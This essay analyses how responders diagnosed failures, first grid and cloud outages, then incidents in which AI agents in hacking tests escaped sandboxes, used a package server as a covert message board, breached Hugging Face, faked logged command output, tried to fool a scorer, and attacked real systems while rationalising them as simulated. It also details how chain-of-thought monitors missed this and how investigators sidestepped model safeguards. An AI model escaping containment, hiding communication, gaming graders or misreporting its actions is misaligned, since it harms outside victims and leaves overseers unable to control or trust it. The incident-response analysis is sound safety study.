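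A lot of money now depends on whether the blackout was foreseeable. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the head of the large Spanish utilities' association claims REE failed to act on multiple alerts set off by weaknesses in voltage control before the blackout. The utilities have an obvious interest in blaming REE, and REE has an interest in calling the event unprecedented. In November 2026 the energy company Repsol sued Spanish power firms for €120 million over the blackout, according to Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E's panel expressly declined to assign liability.

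Another ENTSO-E panel soon blamed the same cause, overvoltage, for a blackout in North Macedonia, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026. Grid operators who see the voltage climb now have two cases to compare it with.

The Iberian blackout was the rarest of these events, but it may have required less of a change in thinking than the faulty processors did. Engineers already knew that high voltage disconnects generators, but they had not expected it to black out two countries. The engineer at Facebook, by contrast, had to accept that a computer with clean logs was getting arithmetic wrong. The blackout was therefore closer to what SNAFUcatchers call a situational surprise than to a fundamental one.

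### Recovery without an explanation

| Case | Service restored | Cause found |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | DynamoDB's addresses after 2 hours 37 minutes; everything after about 14½ hours | Faulty DNS record after 50 minutes; no time given for the race condition |
| Roblox | After 73 hours | Streaming after about 50 hours; the storage fault days after the outage |
| Facebook's processor | No time given | Can take months for this kind of error |
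| Iberian blackout | After about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain | Overvoltage named in June 2025; full findings after almost 11 months |

Spain and Portugal had power again before anyone had a full explanation for the blackout. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from the EU agency for energy regulators, shows that the investigation was still being organized on May 5. Roblox likewise reopened before it understood why some of its leader servers were slow. To restore service, responders often need to know only where a failure is or which condition keeps it going.

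Roblox's first 50 hours are the exception. Restarting Consul from a clean copy didn't help for long because streaming was still on, so the problem returned with the traffic. In Spain, the mix of voltage, load and generation that caused the collapse had gone by the time operators rebuilt the grid. A restart is much more likely to work when the cause of the failure has passed, but responders facing something new usually can't tell whether it has until they try. A restart that works at first and then fails is fairly strong evidence that the cause is still present.

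### What failed fixes are worth as evidence

Each failed fix at Roblox should also have made the usual causes less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of outages have an unfamiliar cause, and that a standard fix works in 70% of outages with a familiar cause and 5% of the others. The chance that the cause is unfamiliar then rises to 6% after one failed fix and 39% after three.

But the three failures have to be independent. Replacing a server and then moving to larger servers both test whether the machines are at fault, so the second failure adds less evidence than the first. If Roblox's team had treated them as one test, its three failed fixes would have counted as only two, and the figure would be 17%. A team that wants to learn from failed fixes should therefore choose ones that test different ideas. It should also consider that a fix may have failed because there were two causes.

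Roblox's engineers first studied the demands that other services placed on Consul. After about 36 hours, Consul failed under a light load, so they began examining what it was doing internally, and they found the streaming problem about 14 hours later. Similarly, AWS's engineers restarted the lease managers only after several attempts had failed. Engineers at Facebook and Google changed direction more because errors kept coming from the same machines than because a fix had failed.

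### Who had the right idea

The person who first proposed the correct explanation is hard to identify. AWS refers only to "engineers", and Roblox refers to a team that included HashiCorp staff. Companies leave names out of postmortems partly to avoid blaming anyone, but this also hides whether the answer came from a specialist, a newcomer or someone the others had initially ignored. REN's early remark about voltage is the closest these cases come to a named source, but it was an explanation for the Portuguese disconnections, not the whole blackout.

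The Roblox outage shows that calling the right experts early may not be enough. HashiCorp's staff knew Consul better than anyone and were involved from the first day. Their company had tested streaming at a similar scale without seeing the problem, which occurred only when there were many streams and the data changed rapidly. That test may well have made streaming seem a less likely cause. Experts can rule out many explanations quickly, but they are also the most likely to remember why a particular failure should not be possible.

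## How OpenAI and Hugging Face read the signs of the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems, although nobody had told them to. Staff at both companies had to identify a kind of intruder they had never encountered, and each company could see only part of the agents' activity.

Most of the evidence comes from accounts that the companies wrote after sharing their findings with each other, especially the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The main exception is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company posted on July 16. That was four days before anyone knew whose agents had broken in, so it is the account least affected by hindsight.

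### Notes on a package server

OpenAI's test machines were supposed to have little or no access to the internet. Agents installed software from an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores and delivers software packages. On May 12, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. By May 26, some had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

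Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted this or whom the team told, and it reports no action in response.

The continued training may have mattered more than anything that happened to the server. The model behind most of the July intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. It trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. A response in May could therefore have changed the model as well as the server.

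### June 27

On June 27, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a machine tries many connections on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents in the test were using the package server as a message board and as a "network pivot", a machine used to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation could continue.

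The pivot was much stronger evidence of trouble than the scanning. Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a particular program to attack. The instructions made it clear that the agent should use only one specified security hole, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. An agent that followed those instructions had no need to send traffic through a package server, so responders had good evidence that agents had gone beyond the test, however normal the scanning looked.

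Checking the package server's list of accounts might have told them more. On the evening of June 26, agents had gained administrator rights on the server and created two administrator accounts within about 20 minutes. Anyone who looked at the list the next day would probably have seen two accounts that no employee had made. An agent that was only scanning would not have created them, so finding them would have ruled out scanning alone as the explanation. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone checked.

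It also does not explain why the staff let the run continue. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. They may have thought the sandbox was still holding, or doubted that they had the authority to stop a research run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and is building tools to halt evaluations quickly, so stopping one was probably not simple in June. If so, Weick's theory would predict that the staff were slow to see a reason to stop the run.

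### The outage and the restart

The agents overloaded the package server, and it became unavailable late on July 4. Overload was a correct explanation of the outage, but it didn't identify the source of the load. While restoring the server the next day, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They found an unauthorized administrator account and add-on programs that let the agents run commands on the server.

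The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running at 01:16 on July 6, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, reported it to Artifactory's maker, and removed the shared login from new workloads. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

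The response was quick and mostly sound by the standards of an ordinary break-in. The team preserved the evidence before rebuilding, as Google and NIST advise. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. One team had seen the message board in May, and on-call responders had identified it again on June 27. OpenAI does not explain why neither finding reached those leaders.

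The repairs closed a security hole but did not change the agents' tendency to look for one when they got stuck. If they kept looking, they would probably find another, so the restart was in effect a test of whether closing the hole was enough. The result came within hours. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, agents reached the open internet again, and later that day they built a new message board by a different method.

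OpenAI did not notice. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams calls it "nothing short of negligence" that the company added no monitoring after learning that agents were targeting the server. "Negligence" is a strong word, but OpenAI's list of the changes it made on July 5 and 6 supports the criticism, because it includes new restrictions but no new monitoring. Closer monitoring would have been useful whichever explanation was right, and it would have quickly shown if the repair had failed. An early check might have been falsely reassuring, though, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on July 6 had failed.

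### Hugging Face recognizes an agent

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset. Early the next morning, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose its secrets. By that afternoon, they were running commands on the company's machines. They went from one such machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

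Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the security alerts that matter. The company discovered the intrusion by correlating several signals. Each of the early probes was too weak for anyone to escalate, according to Rob T. Lee, who helped write an industry post-mortem and described it for the training organization SANS. But ten independent signs that are each only twice as likely during an intrusion as at other times would together raise the odds of an intrusion about a thousandfold. Signs can only be combined if they reach the same person or program, and OpenAI's three sets of observations about the package server apparently did not.

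Hugging Face also worked out that the intruder was an AI agent. It described thousands of actions spread over a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, controlled through channels that kept moving between public services. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee helped write, lists further signs of an AI agent, including repeated actions and made-up log entries. Lee adds that the evidence was full of agents' monologues. The monologues and made-up entries were probably the best clues. Human intruders with good scripts can also repeat actions and do many things at once, but they have little reason to leave long passages of reasoning behind.

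Hugging Face wrote that the case matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting. This expectation helped its staff recognize the agent, but it came with an assumption about who was behind it. The company said it did not know whether the intruder was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly available model without any. Both possibilities suggest a hostile person, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The main model was in fact an unreleased prototype running in its maker's own test. Hugging Face had noticed that the agents' software appeared to be built on a tool for security research, which was a clue to the model's origin.

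The mistake about intent did little harm. Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, which would have worked whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign government or a runaway test. The company also said it did not know which model was responsible, so it had no accusation to withdraw. Reporting the intrusion to the police was reasonable given what it knew.

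Hugging Face's investigators first asked leading commercial models to analyze the logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions partly from the agents' own logs, which it had retrieved from an outside machine the agents were using as a base.

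According to Lee, the company's staff could not tell leftover test code from real malicious software, so they also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure without waiting to identify each suspicious file. This was safer than relying on an uncertain diagnosis, though it must have been expensive at that scale.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, but the attack had already weakened. At around 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. The lockout was therefore only part of the reason the intrusion ended. At least one of the remaining agents mistook the lockout for an outage. It reasoned that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

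### The two investigations meet

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17, it already had some reason to wonder whether its own tests were involved. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates the contact to July 16.) Hugging Face had described an autonomous agent that seemed to use a security research tool, and less than two weeks earlier agents in a hacking test had taken over OpenAI's package server. Searching those agents' records for Hugging Face's name would have taken little effort, so even a 1% chance of a connection would have justified the search. But OpenAI thought it had closed the agents' way out, and the people who contacted Hugging Face may not have known about the earlier break-in.

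At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and, at 17:37, began stopping the runs, five and a half hours after the alert. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took control of the machine the package server ran on. OpenAI does not say when its staff established the cause, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay went into diagnosis and how much into deciding to act.

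The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident. Hugging Face had also come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. An unrelated intruder would have been very unlikely to leave all three traces. The credential match alone might have been a coincidence, since the agents had found some credentials in public, where another intruder could have found them too.

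So Hugging Face had evidence naming the server's owner, though OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed it. If the two companies had compared technical details on July 17, they might have made the connection before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

OpenAI's first public account made its part in the detection sound larger than it was. After describing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". The August report clarifies that the July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own network and that staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at the time.

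Nearly all the most important signs came at weekends. June 27 and July 4, a US holiday, were both Saturdays, and responders found the break-in at the package server on a Sunday. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over another weekend, and the July 19 alert came on a Sunday. Neither company blames its staffing, but Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

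### What METR and Redwood found

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never used the board.

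Wijk and colleagues also revised the usual explanation of the attack. Both companies had at first concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but the researchers found that the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents' written reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents had obtained their answers, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

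Hugging Face would have found this hard to infer. A responder who thought the intruders wanted the answers might have expected them to leave once they had found some. Staff at both companies could describe the intrusion accurately and stop it without knowing its purpose, but they needed the agents' reasoning to understand why it lasted so long.

Agents' logs are less reliable as evidence because agents sometimes faked the recorded output of commands. They did so in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those reviewed. The examples were small experiments, and the agents left visible traces when they set up the deception. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked output, unless OpenAI means that agents never altered a record after it was stored. Either way, responders who check an agent's log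 for the commands that caused an alert should compare it with network records that the agent can't reach.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had deliberately deceived them, but could not rule it out. Their counts are probably a good guide to the scale of the intrusion, but their account of the attacking agents' motives depends more on the analysis agents' judgment.

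The investigation does not assess OpenAI's staff. OpenAI limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The parties also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. Outsiders must therefore rely on OpenAI's account of what happened on June 27 and why evaluations resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, so this may change.

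### Cause, category and severity

Responders investigating an alert must judge what produced it, what kind of event it belongs to, and how serious it is. They can get one of these right and another wrong. OpenAI has not published its staff's reasoning, so the OpenAI entries in the last two columns of this table are partly inferred from what the staff did.

| Responders | Cause | Kind of event | Severity |
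|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 27 | Agents in a hacking test, which was correct but incomplete | Probably normal behavior for such a test | Too low to stop the run |
| OpenAI, July 5 to 7 | Agents had taken over the package server, which was correct | A security hole | High until they had patched the server |
| Hugging Face, July 13 to 16 | An autonomous agent, which was correct | A hostile attack, which was wrong about intent | High enough for a lockout and a large rebuild |
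| OpenAI, July 19 and 20 | Agents in a hacking test, which was correct | A break-in by its own agents, later with an outside victim | High enough to shut the test down everywhere |

OpenAI's responders correctly identified the source of the port sweep on June 27 but responded inadequately, while Hugging Face responded well despite being wrong about who was behind the agent. In most of the outages described earlier, responders lost time because they misidentified the cause. At OpenAI, identifying the source correctly may have done harm, because an alert with a known source can seem to need no further work.

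The kind of event determines whom responders call. The security team can patch a hole that agents have used, but if the agents have ignored the limits of their task, the researchers who train them also need to ask whether they will do so again. OpenAI concedes that agents' behavior may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In CyberScoop's reading, OpenAI's report treats the intrusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security. An alignment researcher on the July 5 response might have objected to restarting the same test with the same model. IANS's specialists recommend deciding in advance which agent behaviors, such as scanning or using someone else's credentials, count as an incident.

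Severity depends on what could happen next as well as on the damage so far. By June 27 the agents had caused no outage and no known harm outside the company. But they had shown that they could use a shared server to access areas they were not supposed to, and pausing one evaluation would have been a small, reversible step. The reasoning behind action thresholds implies that the staff should have paused it even if they thought serious harm was very unlikely.

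Pausing that run would not have been enough to protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked the company belonged to runs that OpenAI started after July 7. A pause on June 27 would have helped only if someone had used the time to find the administrator accounts, tell the people in charge about the message board and question whether the test should run at all. The larger failure that day was probably not passing the finding on.

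### Hindsight or missed warnings

OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post, published the same day, says they "should have". The post also lists weak escalation among the contributing causes. Critics were harsher. Axios wrote that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stressed that OpenAI had known in late May that agents were reaching the internet.

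One of the company's teams knew of the observation in May, but it never reached the leaders who handled the July break-in, so even more vigilant leaders could not have weighed it. The company is still responsible for how information moves between its teams, and that is what needs fixing.

OpenAI's appeal to hindsight is most persuasive for May. A team that watches thousands of agents in training will see many odd things, and OpenAI doesn't say how many similar observations its staff made that spring. Even so, forbidden internet access was a containment failure, whatever came of it. By June 27, responders had found agents using a shared server to move around the network. By July 7, the company had confirmed that agents had taken over that server, and it let the same kind of test use a repaired copy. The people who approved the restart could have asked what the agents would do when they got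 stuck again, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

Executives had apparently also heard a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report based on internal messages and unnamed employees. According to the report, two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to get the models out on time. The warning apparently did not mention the package server, so it is little help in judging what the on-call staff should have concluded on June 27. But the executives' reply suggests that pausing a test may have been harder in practice than the small disruption involved would imply.

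OpenAI believes that its current monitors, which read agents' chains of thought but were not running on these evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, because some agents wrote openly that they were attacking real systems, and one called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". However, OpenAI made the monitors better at spotting this behavior after it knew what had happened. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do on June 27.

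## How Alibaba and Anthropic diagnosed misbehavior by their own models

OpenAI's staff traced the odd activity on their network to a hacking test fairly quickly, but engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba first had to work out that a model was involved. Anthropic knew from the transcripts which of its models had broken into outside systems, but within six weeks it withdrew its first explanation of why they had done so.

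### Firewall alerts at Alibaba

ROME is an openly available AI agent that writes software and runs commands. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a program adjusts it toward whatever scores well. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes what went wrong in a few paragraphs. The real incident closely resembles the invented alert from the training cluster.

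Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, and the team met urgently. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, such as a mistake in the controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. Both guesses were sensible. Thieves often mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and a cluster of expensive processors is an obvious target.

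But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The engineers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes, or attempts at a task, in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent issuing the commands that led to the traffic. In one case it had opened a reverse tunnel, a connection to an outside machine that let that machine reach back into the network. It had also used the team's processors for mining. The task instructions did not call for any of this.

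The comparison could distinguish between the explanations because the traffic's timing should differ depending on its cause. A gap in the outgoing controls only lets traffic through, so something else must still be sending it. An intruder would have little reason to follow the agent's schedule and would probably keep sending traffic between episodes. As in the invented alert, only traffic sent by the agent should start and stop with the agent's work.

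A match in time can still be weak evidence. The team's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so some agent is running code at almost every moment, and nearly any alert would coincide with agent activity whatever its cause. The engineers therefore had to tie each alert to a particular episode. Suppose an unrelated alert had a one in 10 chance (an invented figure) of falling in an episode in which the agent opened an outside connection from the same machine. Four unrelated, independent alerts would all match by coincidence only once in 10,000 times. The commands in the logs were even stronger evidence, because they showed how the traffic arose as well as when.

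The team left out much of what another responder would want to know, including dates, the number of alerts, the logs, how long it took to suspect the agent, and who owned the outside machine. The owner matters because an intruder could have acted through the agent, by hiding instructions in a file it read or malicious code in a package it installed, and the traffic would still have matched the agent's episodes. The team concludes that the behavior arose spontaneously during reinforcement learning, which is plausible, but it does not describe checking for planted instructions. It clearly knew of the danger, since it later planted instructions itself to create training examples.

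The team also doesn't explain how the traffic got past the sandbox's own limits on network access, so the first guess, a misconfiguration, may have been partly right.

### Anthropic's first explanation

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar incidents. The disclosure, rather than any alert, had given it reason to look for a very unlikely cause. Anthropic stopped all such tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. Three organizations were affected, and the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

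The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

In one exercise, Mythos 5 read that the fictional company's staff installed a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and spent hundreds of steps looking for one, for a phone number, and for money to pay for the number. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

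Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its makers intend. The paper said the false instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulated. Anthropic also found it somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three models, an unnamed research model, stopped its attack after recognizing that its target was real.

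Some of the July evidence already fit this explanation badly. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real system but continued anyway. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued itself out of the worry, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. Anthropic reported all this but still treated the models' stated beliefs as the main reason for what they did. The press reported the belief as fact. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) says Mythos 5 uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

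Anthropic revised its diagnosis on September 9, after finding a fourth incident in August. It regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which a model continues a task even when doing so could cause harm. The fourth incident contributed little to this change, because Anthropic's detailed experiments all concerned the first three.

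### Rerunning the decision

Investigators can return a model to the moment of a decision and change the information it has, which they can't do with a human intruder. They cut the transcript at a chosen step, edit it, and run the model from there many times, often with a second model simulating the computers it is attacking. Anthropic calls this resampling.

Resampling can help distinguish a belief that causes an action from one that only accompanies it. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, it should have attacked less often when the internet looked real. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When Anthropic added signs of a real network, such as genuine certificate information, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Yet it acted outside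 the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs.

The belief had some effect. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. It stopped when real harm was certain but often continued when harm was only likely. In terms of action thresholds, it behaved as though a needless pause would be far worse than an attack on a stranger.

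A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task also worked, but not for long. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three steps of its own work followed the reminder. This looks much like fixation in people. The model may have continued partly because it had already started.

Opus 4.7 responded to different clues. It acted against the real company in 69% of replays. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years hardly changed this (67%), which makes sense for a model that already thought the company was real. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero, because this model had wrongly assumed that it had permission.

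Resampling also undermined the hopeful lesson that Anthropic had drawn, with caveats, from the research model in July. The run behind that lesson was probably lucky. In replays of up to 10 actions, starting from the moment it recognized a real company, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every 10 actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions in 43% of cases. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

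| Model | How it described its targets | What held it back in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulation | An outright statement that the host was real, or a very recent reminder of the limits |
| Research model | Parts of a replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real, or a way to quit |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Signs that it had no permission |
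| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Anthropic ran no replays, but the model had tried to quit eight times |

The July explanation, that the models thought they were in a simulation, fits at most the first two rows.

In a replay, the model starts with a record of its own earlier steps, some of them already harmful, and may keep acting harmfully for that reason alone. Replays are therefore more reliable for comparing one set of clues with another than for estimating how often a model would misbehave from a fresh start.

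### Whether the evidence was readable

To test whether Mythos 5 could tell a real network from an imitation, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each output that the original had received, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so at only three steps, or about 1%. The research model did somewhat better. While debating whether the internet was real, it read 31% of the evidence as indicating that it was, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

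These gaps probably overstate the bias. The fresh copies had not read the instructions describing a simulation, which would lead even a fair-minded reader to start with a lower probability that anything was real. But that reader should still change their mind as the evidence mounts. Mythos 5 instead kept expanding its idea of the simulation to fit whatever it found. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. Because it assumed the simulation might contain anything, it could not treat any observation as evidence against it. Klein and colleagues would call this preserving a frame.

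The UK AI Security Institute found the same habit in a separate incident in July. During one of the institute's hacking tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. A human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it is little evidence either way. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions. However, the investigators knew the maintainer was real, which may have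 made arguments for that view look sounder to them.

They also compared the model's answers about the attack with its actions. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that suggested the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four, the model usually answered, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples. Five other models, two of them from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people.

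The institute and Anthropic shared findings while investigating this incident, so their conclusions about it are not fully independent. But the institute does not sell the model, and this incident was separate from the ones behind Anthropic's September diagnosis.

### Signals from inside the model

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model's internal activity was inconsistent with what it said. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns that activity into a written description. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of those (19%) the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. Interpreting this result would require the same figure for a model that really is in a simulation.

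The tool can also produce false descriptions. When Mythos 5 answered questions about its conduct, some of the tool's descriptions included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". That might reveal a hidden motive, or it might just summarize what the model was doing, since it was writing a justification then. Consistent signs of this kind appeared in only 4% of the answers Anthropic examined. The company calls its evidence from the model's internals weak and inconclusive, and the revised diagnosis does not depend on it.

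### A suspect that explains itself

An agent's chain of thought is useful because responders rarely get a running account from the cause of an outage. Hugging Face relied on such material to recognize its intruder. But the agent is also the suspect, so its account may be unreliable. Mythos 5 would have written that its surroundings were simulated whether it had weighed the evidence honestly or was looking for a reason to go on, so the statement does little to show which was true. The culprit behind the xz Utils backdoor posed a similar problem by explaining away the backdoor's errors as routine bugs.

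An agent's admissions are stronger evidence than its excuses, because an agent that is doing nothing wrong has little reason to write that it is attacking real systems, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Responders can also separate the actions recorded in a log from the reasons the agent gives for them. Alibaba's engineers needed only the agent's commands to diagnose its misbehavior.

Questioning the model directly is of limited help, because a responder's impression can depend on when and how they ask. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the PyPI plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. It was also twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the question was framed as a private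 note that its operators would not read. When the model admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model stopped or cut back its plans in 7% of these cases and withdrew the admission in 56%.

The same account can also mislead an automated monitor. The monitor that would have missed this incident flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic hid the reasoning. However, hiding the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused, and the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and their results. A laboratory could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when either raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

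Nobody has established that Mythos 5 knew its account was false. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Responders may not have to settle this, because Mythos 5 fell short of the standard in Claude's constitution even if it was sincere. The constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act, advises Claude to "behave as if the consequences may be real" even if it suspects a test (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

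### What the misconfiguration still explains

The first diagnosis was incomplete, but discarding it would be a mistake. Anthropic still calls a configuration error the proximate cause and believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also stresses the misconfiguration and denies that a model decided to break out.

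Other faults in the tests pushed the models toward real targets. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its target off the network and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work. When Anthropic started the research model from the point where its target had disappeared and gave it a way to give up without penalty, it gave up within four steps every time. A working way to quit might have prevented that incident without any change to the model or the network.

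In the British incident, by contrast, the institute had turned internet access on deliberately. Mythos 5 still took forbidden actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's behavior therefore did not depend on an accidental connection. But the institute acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behavior "to some degree", The Record reported.

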